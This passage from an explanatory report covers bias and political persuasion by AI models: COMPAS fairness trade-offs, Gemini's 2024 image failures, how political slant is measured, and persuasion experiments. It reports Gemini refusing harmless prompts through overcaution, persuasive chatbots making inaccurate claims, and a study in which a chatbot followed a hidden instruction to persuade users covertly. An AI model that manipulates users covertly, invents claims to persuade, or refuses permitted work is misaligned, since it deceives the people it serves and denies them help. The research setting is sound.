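
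If training on conversations about race makes models favour Black applicants, a copy trained without those conversations should show less of this preference but still respond to qualifications. If that copy favours Black applicants just as much, the better explanation would be that post-training makes models more sensitive to everything in a résumé. Another copy, trained with a reward model that scores African American English accurately, would show whether reward models add to the dialect penalty.

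Outside researchers could do much of this with Olmo 3, because the Allen Institute has published its training data and the model versions from each stage of training. They can't do the same for GPT-3.5, so OpenAI would have to run the audit on the pretrained model and each later version to find out where the preference for white names came from.

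## Whose standard of fairness or political neutrality a model should meet

Developers have to decide what "unbiased" means before they can train a model to be unbiased. The hiring audits mostly test whether a decision changes when only the applicant's name does, while New York's law requires a comparison of how often a tool selects people from each group. If the groups have different qualifications, a tool that ignores names will still select them at different rates, so it can pass the audit and look biased by New York's measure. Political neutrality also has to be defined, because giving each side equal space can conflict with being accurate.

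### The dispute over COMPAS

American courts use a program called COMPAS that scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of committing another crime. In May 2016, the news organisation ProPublica reported that the scores were biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, the company that created COMPAS, denied it.

For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica reporters obtained the COMPAS scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, from 2013 and 2014, then searched public records for new arrests within two years. They treated any score above 4 as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

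| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms: share of those who did not reoffend who scored above 4 | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Misses: share of reoffenders who scored 4 or less | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Precision: share of those scoring above 4 who reoffended | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

ProPublica emphasised the false alarms and misses. Broward County used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial, so a false alarm could keep someone in jail. False alarms were almost twice as common for Black defendants as for white defendants.

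Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* rejected the conclusion, arguing that COMPAS had similar precision for both races. Defendants who scored above 4 had roughly the same chance of reoffending whatever their race, so a judge could read the score the same way for any defendant. Other critics of ProPublica made the related point that COMPAS was calibrated, meaning that people with the same score reoffended at about the same rate across races.

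One person quoted in ProPublica's reply thought the tool might be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective but biased from the defendant's. A judge who sees a high score wants to know how far to trust it, while a defendant who won't reoffend wants to know the chance of getting a high score anyway. The law professor Danielle Citron sided with the defendants because she sees preventing false accusations as the whole point of due process.

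Correcting a mistake in ProPublica's data doesn't settle the argument. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that the data gave a two-year reoffending rate of 45.1% instead of the correct 36.2%. The correction changes the precision figures but has little effect on the rates of false alarms and misses.

### Why the measures conflict

Northpointe could not satisfy both sides unless its predictions were perfect. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that this follows from the groups' different base rates, meaning the share of each group that reoffends. In the Broward data, the base rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

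Suppose 500 of the 1,000 people in group A will reoffend, and 200 of the 1,000 in group B will. In both groups, a tool flags 70% of the people who will reoffend (its detection rate), and 70% of the people it flags do reoffend (its precision).

In group A, the tool detects 350 of the 500 reoffenders. Those 350 are 70% of everyone it flags, so it flags 500 people in total. The other 150 are among the 500 people who won't reoffend, which makes the false alarm rate 30%. In group B, it detects 140 of the 200 reoffenders and flags 200 people in total, so it wrongly flags 60 of the 800 who won't reoffend, a false alarm rate of 7.5%.

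The same steps work for any numbers. If *p* is the base rate, then:

False alarm rate = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × detection rate

The first term is 1 for group A and 0.25 for group B. If precision and detection are the same for both groups, people in group A who won't reoffend are four times as likely as those in group B to get a false alarm. A better tool gives fewer people false alarms but doesn't change this ratio. If precision and detection both rose to 95%, the false alarm rates would be 5% for group A and 1.25% for group B.

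A court could equalise false alarm rates only by giving up something else. If the tool wrongly flagged 30% of group B's non-reoffenders, as it does in group A, its precision in group B would fall to 37%, and a flagged person there would be much less likely to reoffend than one in group A. If the tool instead cut group A's false alarm rate to 7.5% while keeping its precision at 70%, it would detect only about 88 of that group's 500 reoffenders.

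Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for tools that give each person a probability. They set three conditions:

- scores are calibrated within each group, so that of the people who score 30%, about 30% reoffend
- people who reoffend have the same average score in both groups
- people who don't reoffend have the same average score in both groups

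A tool can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or if the groups have the same base rate. To see why, let *x* be the average score of people who reoffend and *y* the average score of people who don't. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so *px* + (1 − *p*)*y* = *p*. Rearranging gives:

*y* = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × (1 − *x*)

If the base rates differ, the term in square brackets differs between the groups, but *x* and *y* must be the same in both. The only solution is *x* = 1 and *y* = 0, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a tool can come close to meeting all three conditions only when one of the two exceptions nearly holds. Their result applies to human decisions as well as software, so a court can't avoid the conflict by going back to judges' own estimates.

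The mathematics doesn't determine which measure a court should choose, and Chouldechova describes fairness as a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one. The choice depends partly on what happens to people with high scores. Suppose a court gives three years to everyone the tool flags and one year to everyone else. In the example above, people who wouldn't have reoffended would serve an average of 1.6 years in group A and 1.15 years in group B. If a high score instead brought extra help to stay out of trouble, a false alarm would do less harm and a miss might do more. The people who decide how to use the score therefore help determine whether its errors are unjust, as the institutional view holds.

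The base rates are open to dispute. ProPublica counted new arrests, as Northpointe had in its own research, so the rates have the same weakness as the arrest records used in predictive policing. If police arrest Black people more often for the same conduct, part of the gap between 51% and 39% comes from policing. A tool could then achieve equal precision for both groups by accurately predicting the unequal policing.

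Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2016) wrote in the Washington Post that a "subtle ethical question" lay beneath the technical argument. By then, Wisconsin's Supreme Court had cited the controversy over COMPAS in a ruling that upheld the tool's use in sentencing.

### Gemini's false history

Trying to avoid one kind of bias can create another. In February 2024, Google's chatbot Gemini produced pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings and appeared to refuse requests for pictures of white people, according to Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024). Google stopped Gemini from making pictures of people about three weeks after launching the feature.

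Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people because someone who asks for a picture of football players probably doesn't want them all to have the same ethnicity. The tuning failed to account for prompts where a range was clearly wrong. The model also became much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts. Raghavan gave no technical details that would let outsiders check this account.

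A request for a picture of football players has no single correct answer, but a picture of German soldiers in 1943 can be historically false. Many requests fall between these two cases. If a tenth of a country's chief executives were women, a model asked for 100 pictures of chief executives could defensibly show 10 women to match reality or 50 to avoid reinforcing a stereotype, but the same set of pictures couldn't do both.

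The episode is a good example of misalignment in the broad sense, because Google wanted variety only where it made sense but trained for variety more generally. It is less clear whether it was misalignment in the narrow sense, because the image generator may have had no representation of what Google wanted, in which case the pictures were a design error.

### How researchers measure political slant

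A simple way to measure a model's politics is to give it a multiple-choice questionnaire such as the Political Compass. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) objects that such tests cover only a small part of everyday use and miss bias in realistic conversations. A forced choice also prevents the model from explaining both sides, which many people would consider the neutral answer. The results may therefore reflect what a model can be made to choose more than what it tends to tell people. But questionnaires are easy to repeat, and researchers can compare a model's answers directly with those of voters.

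OpenAI wrote roughly 500 questions covering 100 topics from five political angles. One question on border policy is about security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests, while another begins "Our country is being invaded". A second model scored ChatGPT's answers from 0 (no bias) to 1, based on five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing to answer without a good reason.

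The two GPT-5 models that OpenAI tested scored about 30% lower for political bias than its earlier models, whose worst-case scores were 0.107 and 0.138. Bias was greatest on emotionally charged questions, especially liberal ones. OpenAI also applied the test to a sample of real use and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers showed any sign of political bias.

The 0.01% figure is misleading because it is a share of all answers, and most conversations aren't about politics. If one answer in 100 were political, it would amount to 1% of the political answers. The test also measures a chatbot's manner as well as its political slant. Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views*, argued that the details of OpenAI's paper don't match its talk of objectivity. A chatbot could avoid echoing users' anger or offering its own opinions and still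 choose its facts selectively.

A second method uses paired prompts, which make the same request from opposite sides, such as an essay for a policy and an essay against it. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tested six models on 1,350 such pairs covering 150 topics. A model counted as even-handed on a pair if both answers were similarly detailed, engaged and well supported. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

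Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the grading, which might have favoured Anthropic's models. The company checked a sample with GPT-5, which agreed with Sonnet 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar test agreed with one another only 85% of the time. A greater problem is that Anthropic gave its own models instructions to be even-handed in the system prompt but tested GPT-5 and Gemini without a system prompt, though it acknowledges that system prompts can noticeably affect results. The test also covers mainly American politics, and it grades only single answers, so it could miss a slant that builds up over a long conversation.

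Anthropic has since reported an even-handedness score of 99% for its 5.5 models, according to *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026) by The Stochastic Parrot, a machine-run news site. The site ran 36 prompt pairs of its own on two of these models, and a judge from outside Anthropic rated them even-handed on 34 to 36. That is consistent with a score of 99%, but 36 pairs are too few to tell 99% from 94%.

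A third method is to ask users. Harrison (2025) describes research by Andrew Hall of Stanford and two co-authors, in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in popular models. That agreement makes partisan feeling a less likely explanation for the perceived slant. But the method can't distinguish a slanted answer from an accurate one that happens to support the left.

### Why the tests disagree

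In June 2026, the Washington Post found much more slant than the companies had, after putting more than two dozen political questions to several models (Schaul, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, 2026). Researchers at Dartmouth and Stanford designed the questions to resemble ones people might ask a chatbot. The model behind ChatGPT gave only left-leaning arguments in nearly every answer, and gave only right-leaning ones in a single answer. Gemini presented both sides in more than 90% of its answers. Even Grok, marketed by its makers as having conservative views, cited left-leaning arguments more often on average. According to a summary by the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 (*川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性*, 2026), Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning arguments 43% of the time and both sides 47% of the time, and never gave only right-leaning ones.

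These findings are compatible with Anthropic's high scores, because the tests measure different things. Anthropic mostly told its models which side to take and scored them on whether they served both sides equally. The Post let the models choose which arguments to give. A model could write equally good essays for and against gun control on request, yet give only the arguments for it when asked an open question. Neither test can replace the other, but the Post's is more relevant to people who ask chatbots open questions.

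The Post's results are harder to reconcile with OpenAI's, because covering only one side is one of the five faults OpenAI tested for. The Post tested a later model, and a short list of disputed policies may reveal slant that a broader set of questions would dilute. The results could also depend on how each test decides that an answer is one-sided. OpenAI counts an omission as bias only where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist", so its result depends on who judges which viewpoints are legitimate.

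OpenAI has stated that "ChatGPT shouldn't have political bias in any direction", so a consistent slant goes against what the developer wants and counts as misalignment on the broad view. On the narrow view it may not, because the model might be trying to give a balanced answer and failing. A model that learned what "balanced" means from mostly left-leaning text would learn a skewed idea of the middle.

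### The American order against "woke AI"

In July 2025, President Trump made neutrality a condition for selling language models to the US government. His executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), sets two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" requires them to be nonpartisan and not to manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

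As examples of the problem, the order cites a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, another that refused to celebrate white people's achievements but celebrated those of other races, and a third that responded that a user shouldn't "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse.

Supporters of the order have a reasonable case. The Gemini pictures were a failure of accuracy, and independent tests have found a left-leaning slant. A government has to choose its suppliers somehow, and the order doesn't regulate what companies sell to anyone else. It also doesn't insist on perfect neutrality, since developers may build in an ideological judgment if users prompt it or can readily see it. Developers may meet this requirement by disclosing documents such as the system prompt. The order's definition of DEI includes discrimination by race or sex, so the concerns behind it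 would extend to the hiring models that favoured Black applicants or women.

But that definition also includes "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism", which are research subjects as well as political slogans. A truthful answer about the health-care software that underestimated Black patients' needs might have to discuss one of them. A company afraid of losing a contract could train its model to avoid these subjects, which would make the model less truthful. DEI is also the only dogma the order names. OMB's guidance for carrying out the order, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), dropped the example and refers only to "ideological dogmas".

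That guidance, from the White House's Office of Management and Budget, requires agencies to get from a vendor at least its acceptable use rules, a summary of the model's training and risks, instructions for users, and a way to report violations. Agencies may also ask for the results of bias tests, such as those with paired prompts. They had until March 2026 to update their policies.

Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, supports the aim of unbiased AI in government but thinks the guidance is too weak, because vendors evaluate their own models and agencies need to change existing contracts only where practicable. She wants independent tests, and wants faults reported publicly rather than only to the vendor. She also doubts that the administration applies the standard evenly, because it has expanded its use of Grok despite a coalition's complaint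 that Grok repeated conspiracy theories, including one about South Africa.

The Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, objected that the standard contract terms drafted by the General Services Administration (GSA) were unworkable. It told the agency that the draft relied on vague standards and that language models produce probable answers, so they cannot be perfectly accurate. 商傳媒 reports that the alliance asked the GSA to require "commercially reasonable efforts" instead.

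The GSA's final terms, which became mandatory for new contracts in October 2026, moved in that direction. Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, reports that they require only "reasonable efforts" to prioritise accuracy and objectivity, and mention the "unbiased AI principles" much less often. The government may still test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, supports tests for bias but doesn't know what that phrase means. She worries that officials could use it to exclude companies whose content they dislike.

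That worry has some basis. Trump called Anthropic a "woke" company for refusing to let the Pentagon use its systems without restrictions, according to 商傳媒, although that dispute wasn't about slanted answers. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Will that the shorter terms leave less room for political misuse than the drafts did. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Pentagon has told its buyers that complying with the two principles is mandatory and has given them template contract language they can adapt.

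### Ways to choose a standard

A model can avoid choosing between political views by presenting several of them. Anthropic tells Claude to do this where there is no empirical or moral consensus, and to describe each side's position in terms that side would accept. In the Post's test, Gemini presented both sides nearly every time. Users may also prefer this approach, since the Stanford researchers found that prompting models to be more neutral made people trust them more.

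Under this approach, people can still disagree about where consensus exists. Giving equal space to both sides on whether vaccines cause autism would mislead readers, but a model that presented only one view on whether abortion is wrong would be taking a side. Some disputes, such as the one over immigration's effects on wages, mix facts and values. A developer also has to decide how many views to include, and two sides drawn from American party politics may not suit another country. Presenting several views doesn't help with COMPAS, because a judge has to either release the defendant or not.

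Developers can instead let users choose. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* describes settings that change ChatGPT's tone and instructions without changing the facts. This works for differences of taste, but a user who asks for agreement may have their opinions amplified, which OpenAI's test counts as bias. User choice also doesn't protect third parties. For example, an employer shouldn't get to choose a fairness measure just because it likes the result, since the applicants bear the consequences.

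Another option is to consult the public. OpenAI has held feedback sessions with groups from across the political spectrum, though the company still decides what to do with their comments. A vote would give people more power. Social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, offers methods for counting such votes. But Kierans and colleagues point out that it does not settle whose preferences an AI system should follow. They suggest collecting data on how much different populations value qualities such as honesty and harmlessness, then choosing the balance that produces the least conflict.

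Minimizing total conflict isn't always fair, because the same minority could lose on every subject. Rules against discrimination exist partly to protect people whom a majority would outvote. The outcome can also depend on which population is chosen, because a majority in one country may be a minority in another.

At least one experiment has used public input to train a model. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on them. Anthropic then trained one model on the public's rules and compared it with a model trained on rules the company had written. The model trained on the public's rules showed less social bias on a standard test and did about as well at language and mathematics. The organisers chose to ask only Americans, although people in many other countries use Anthropic's models.

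## Whether chatbots change people's political views

In experiments, one conversation with a chatbot that argues for a policy often shifts people's views of that policy by around ten points on a 100-point scale. But in November 2026, researchers reported that a chatbot had hardly any effect when it slipped political arguments into everyday conversations for eight weeks.

### How a persuasion experiment works

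Participants first rate how strongly they agree with a statement about a policy or candidate, usually from 0 to 100. Researchers randomly assign some of them to chat with a model instructed in its system prompt to argue for one side, and others, the control group, to chat about something unrelated to politics. Everyone then rates the statement again. Suppose the average rating rises from 40 to 52 among people who discussed the policy and from 40 to 42 in the control group. The effect of the conversation is 10 points, because ratings would have risen by 2 points without it.

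Random assignment provides good evidence that the conversation caused the difference, but the researchers paid people to have that conversation. Outside a survey, many people would never discuss the policy with a chatbot, and those who did would also hear from friends, the news and people who disagree with the chatbot.

People can change their rating of a policy without changing their vote. On a scale from 0 to 100, someone who moves from 20 to 30 still opposes the policy, while someone who moves from 48 to 52 has changed sides. Some researchers therefore report the share of people who support the policy. Others report the shift in standard deviations, which compares it with how widely people's answers vary. The effect of the same conversation can look small on one measure and large on another.

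These experiments also don't measure what people think of a campaign that uses chatbots. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, told 3,600 people in the United States and Britain about a planned campaign contact. People found it less acceptable, and trusted the organisation behind it less, if they would be talking to a chatbot instead of a human. They also reacted badly if the aim was to persuade them rather than just inform them. A campaign could therefore win over some of the people its chatbot talks to but put off others who hear about it.

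### What makes a chatbot persuasive

For *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults discuss 707 political issues with 19 models, in conversations averaging nine minutes. The researchers varied the model, its training, its prompt and the information it was given about the participant, and measured how much each change added to the model's persuasiveness.

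| Change | Added effect (points) |
|---|---|
| A later version of GPT-4o with different post-training | 3.5 |
| A reward model that picks the most persuasive reply (open models) | 2.3 |
| A prompt that asks for facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in pretraining | 1.6 |
| A reward model that picks the most persuasive reply (commercial models) | 0.6 |
| Personal data about the participant | 0.4 |

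The researchers trained the reward model on about 56,000 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect of open models from 7.3 points to about 9.6, a gain of roughly a third. The largest gain from any kind of post-training was 51%.

The prompt that asked for facts and evidence was 27% more effective than one that only told the model to be as persuasive as it could. Some techniques that human campaigners use did worse than the basic prompt, including deep canvassing, in which a campaigner listens without judgment and exchanges personal stories, and recasting an issue in terms of the listener's moral values.

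Personal data made little difference to how persuasive the AI was, although many people fear that AI will tailor propaganda to each voter. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) found that messages GPT-4 tailored using data about each reader were no more persuasive than generic ones. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for tailored or interactive messages. The larger 2025 experiments were large enough to detect an advantage of less than half a point from tailoring. They also found that a conversation was 41–52% more persuasive than a 200-word written message, so Argyle and colleagues may have been wrong about interaction, or their conversations may have been less effective.

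Hackenburg and colleagues think that models persuade mainly by supplying a lot of information. They measured information density, the number of fact-checkable claims in each conversation. Across prompts, each additional claim was associated with an increase of about 0.3 points in persuasive effect. Information density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all conditions.

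A model with web search rated 81% of those claims as accurate overall, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. But when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was prompted to give facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. That version was more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was about 13 percentage points lower.

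The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told Meta's Llama 3.1 405B to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The false claims may appear because a model that has to produce many claims quickly runs out of true ones. The reward model scored replies only for persuasiveness, and the share of accurate claims fell, though by just 2.2 points. Under the broad view of alignment, this is a case of an objective that omits something people value.

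The researchers also estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training, prompt and personal data would move people by about 16 points on average, and by 26 points if they started out opposed. About 30% of the claims it made would be inaccurate.

### Voters in three countries

Hause Lin and colleagues tested chatbots on voters before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in 2024. The conversations moved people 2–3 points towards the model's candidate on a 100-point scale. Trump supporters who talked to the pro-Harris model moved almost four points towards her, according to The Star's *Studies* (2025).

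The effects were larger in Canada and Poland, where supporters of the opposition moved by up to 10 points. The samples were about 1,500 people in Canada and 2,100 in Poland, according to Scientific American. In Massachusetts, conversations about a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs also moved people by 10 points or more. American voters probably had firmer views on Trump than on psychedelics.

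Vargiu and Nai compare these results with political advertising, which they estimate changes vote choices by less than one percentage point. The comparison is inexact because Lin and colleagues measured how people rated the candidates right after a conversation, not how they voted. David Rand, one of the study's senior authors, told Scientific American that the American shift was "not a huge effect" but substantially bigger than he would expect from adverts.

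Models were more persuasive when discussing policy than when discussing a candidate's personality. They had instructions to stick to the facts, and most of their claims were accurate. But in all three countries, models arguing for right-leaning candidates made more false claims than models arguing for left-leaning ones. A developer that gives both sides the same model and instructions may therefore still give one side's supporters worse information.

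According to Nature Asia, participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. This may have made them more resistant than people who don't expect an argument, but they had also agreed to listen to one, which may have made them more receptive.

### Campaign adverts and seven newer models

A fairer comparison with advertising tests adverts and chatbots on the same kind of people in the same survey. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, did this with 12,988 Americans in August 2025. Some watched a campaign video of up to a minute in favour of lower college fees for immigrants in the country illegally, which raised the share of people who supported the policy by 13.5 percentage points. Conversations with four models raised it by an average of 20.3 points.

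The researchers also planned to test a video arguing against a higher minimum wage, but a fault left the screen blank. They instead used an earlier study's estimate of the video's effect, which was 5.9 points, compared with 13.6 for the models. The models' advantage may come partly from the time people spent with them, since they typically wrote more than 600 words to each person, which takes longer to read than the video takes to watch.

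In November 2025, the same team tested newer models on 6,157 people, with each model arguing against the participant's existing view. The table shows the percentage-point increase in the share of people who took the model's side.

| Model | Both prompts together | Basic prompt | Prompt that asks for facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.7 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 15.6 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
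| Gemini 3 | 14.7 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 11.8 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

Claude models came first in both experiments, and Grok 4 was usually last. The margins of error are wide enough that the order of the other two could be due to chance. The researchers tested only two policies, so a different topic might change the ranking.

The facts prompt, which the researchers copied from Hackenburg and colleagues, made GPT-5 about half as persuasive. This is a problem for the theory that more information always persuades better. With the basic prompt, GPT-5 often suggested actions people could take, such as calling their state representative. A model rated 4,790 of the conversations for ten strategies. Suggestions of this kind were the most strongly associated with changes of opinion, while named sources and numbers had almost no association.

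This evidence is weaker than it looks, because nobody assigned the strategies at random. For example, a chatbot may suggest calling a representative only after someone has started to agree. A reply can also contain many claims without naming a source, so the ratings don't measure information density. But the GPT-5 results do come from random assignment, and they show that asking a model for facts can backfire.

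### Chatbots against expert humans

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders. Participants discussed one of ten British policies by text without being told whether their partner was a person or a model. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the policies, spent an average of eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

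| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's advantage (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a coaching tool. Debaters could practise against the AI, see which of their past conversations had worked and read what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards, they were 1 point more persuasive, a gain small enough to be due to chance, and the AI was still 4.1 points more persuasive than they were.

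The AI lost its advantage when the researchers slowed it down and shortened its replies. It normally replied within a second and wrote 294 words at a time, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. In one version of the experiment, the researchers limited it to about 55 words and made it wait 92 seconds before each reply. Its advantage over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a margin of error of less than 2 points.

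This supports the theory of information density. The limits cut the AI's checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across all human and AI groups, those that made more claims persuaded people more. Participants also thought the slower AI made weaker arguments and taught them less. But they enjoyed the slower conversations less and felt less understood, so the number of claims may not explain the whole difference.

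The setting also favoured the AI. Competitive debaters train to speak, and canvassers probably have more practice talking than typing. The researchers stopped everyone from pasting text, and human persuaders couldn't start typing until their partner had replied. People might also be more persuasive face to face, or with friends who already trust them.

Participants were bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether participants thought the persuader had lied. This makes it harder to separate persuasion from manipulation, because people can't properly weigh a reason if they don't know it is false.

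In a final experiment, the researchers measured what people did as well as what they thought. They recruited 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity Save the Children for seven years. Participants talked to a canvasser, to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a model that discussed something else, then chose how much of a £1 bonus to donate. The canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude by 21.3 pence. But participants were giving away a small sum they had only just received, to a cause that few people oppose. A vote or a large donation could be much harder to influence.

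### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

For a field experiment published in November 2026, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built their own chatbot service with web search, voice and a choice of two models. They invited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, they randomly assigned 3,160 users to three groups:

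- 1,422 people used a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone
- 1,106 people used the same chatbot without the instruction
- 632 people also used the ordinary chatbot, but had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end

The chatbot had a hidden instruction to wait until a conversation turned to a subject such as jobs, money or automation. It could then add one or two sentences about basic income, at most once per conversation. The researchers paid all participants to have at least ten conversations a week.

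After five weeks, the chatbot had mentioned basic income to only a third of the covert group. The researchers then added an economics story to the news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, making both changes for all three groups to keep the comparison fair. By the end, 60% of the covert group had seen at least one mention.

The covert arguments moved people's views by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. To make these numbers easier to interpret, the researchers treated one survey question as a vote on paying every adult $1,500 a month. The open conversation shifted the vote by 21 percentage points. The covert arguments shifted it by 1 point, but the true figure could be anywhere from about −2 to 4.

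The covert arguments might have had little effect simply because many people never saw them. If they had no effect on the 40% who never saw one, the whole average effect came from the other 60%. The effect on that 60% would then be:

0.034 / 0.60 ≈ 0.06 standard deviations

This is still only about a sixth of the effect of the open conversation, so the rarity of the arguments explains only part of the gap. The calculation assumes that the hidden instruction could change people's views only through conversations that mentioned basic income. If it also slanted other answers, some of the effect might have occurred among the 40% whose conversations didn't mention basic income, and the effect on the other 60% would be even smaller.

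Velez and colleagues did a stricter version of this calculation. They counted only conversations in which the chatbot argued for its assigned side, since it sometimes mentioned basic income without doing so. The instruction raised the share of people who had such a conversation by 51 percentage points, which gives an effect of 0.068. This version also assumes that the instruction didn't make anyone less likely to have such a conversation.

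The models could change people's views on basic income. In a separate test, a single open conversation with DeepSeek V3.2 or Claude Sonnet 5, the two models in the service, moved people's views by 0.56 and 0.82 standard deviations respectively. The covert arguments were much shorter, with sentences that named basic income typically totaling 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in open conversations.

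Some of the effect may also have worn off before the final survey. About a quarter of respondents had a conversation in the 24 hours before the survey that gave the chatbot an opportunity to make the argument. In that group, the estimated effect on people who saw the argument was 0.14 standard deviations, about two-fifths of the effect of the open conversation. The researchers didn't choose who had these late conversations, so the group may differ from other users.

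More exposure didn't seem to make the chatbot more persuasive. People who had talked a lot about jobs and money before the experiment were expected to give it more openings. The third of participants with the most expected openings had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest, but their views changed no more. Even they averaged fewer than two such conversations, so the experiment can't rule out an effect from dozens.

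People in the covert group were slightly more likely to think the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. A company that tried harder to influence its users might therefore lose more of them.

### What the field experiment leaves open

The experiment tested only one issue, basic income, which the researchers chose because few Americans have firm views about it and because it fits into many conversations. They expect even smaller effects on a more divisive subject, such as abortion. The participants were also an unusual group. Only 4,423 of the nearly five million voters invited enrolled, and all of them had agreed to take part in a study that might show them persuasive material.

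The field experiment also tested only one style of covert argument, a brief aside added through the system prompt. A company could instead train a slant into the model or have it search biased sources. It could also slant the answers when users themselves ask about politics. The Washington Post's test found that some chatbots already give mostly one side's arguments in reply to such questions. The field experiment doesn't measure how those answers affect people's views.

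Questions about elections and voting are a small share of what people ask chatbots. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic for the last week of September 2026, when about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude were about elections or voting and about 0.01% asked for a recommendation on how to vote. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a week would still get 10,000 requests for voting advice, from people who might be especially open to it.

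The results don't contradict the survey experiments, which measure the effect of a long political conversation once it takes place. The field experiment suggests that a chatbot can't easily start such a conversation without being obvious about it. The covert version is more clearly manipulation, since users didn't know about the instruction, but open argument had about ten times the effect.

### How long the effects last

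In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 36–42% of the original change in participants' views remained a month after they talked to GPT-4o. In the study by Lin and colleagues, about a third remained after a month.

The experiments with expert humans had a longer follow-up. In September 2026, the researchers got new ratings from 2,782 participants who had discussed a policy 5 to 10 months earlier. In this group, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, the researchers offered participants another £1. Neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it they gave.

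Because some of the effect remained, it is less likely that participants were just telling researchers what they wanted to hear. But a campaign that relied on a single conversation would need to have it shortly before the election. The effects might last longer if people had many conversations with the same chatbot, which these follow-ups didn't test. Velez and colleagues had planned a second survey four weeks after the first, but cancelled it because the covert effect was already so small.

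### Whether labels and warnings help

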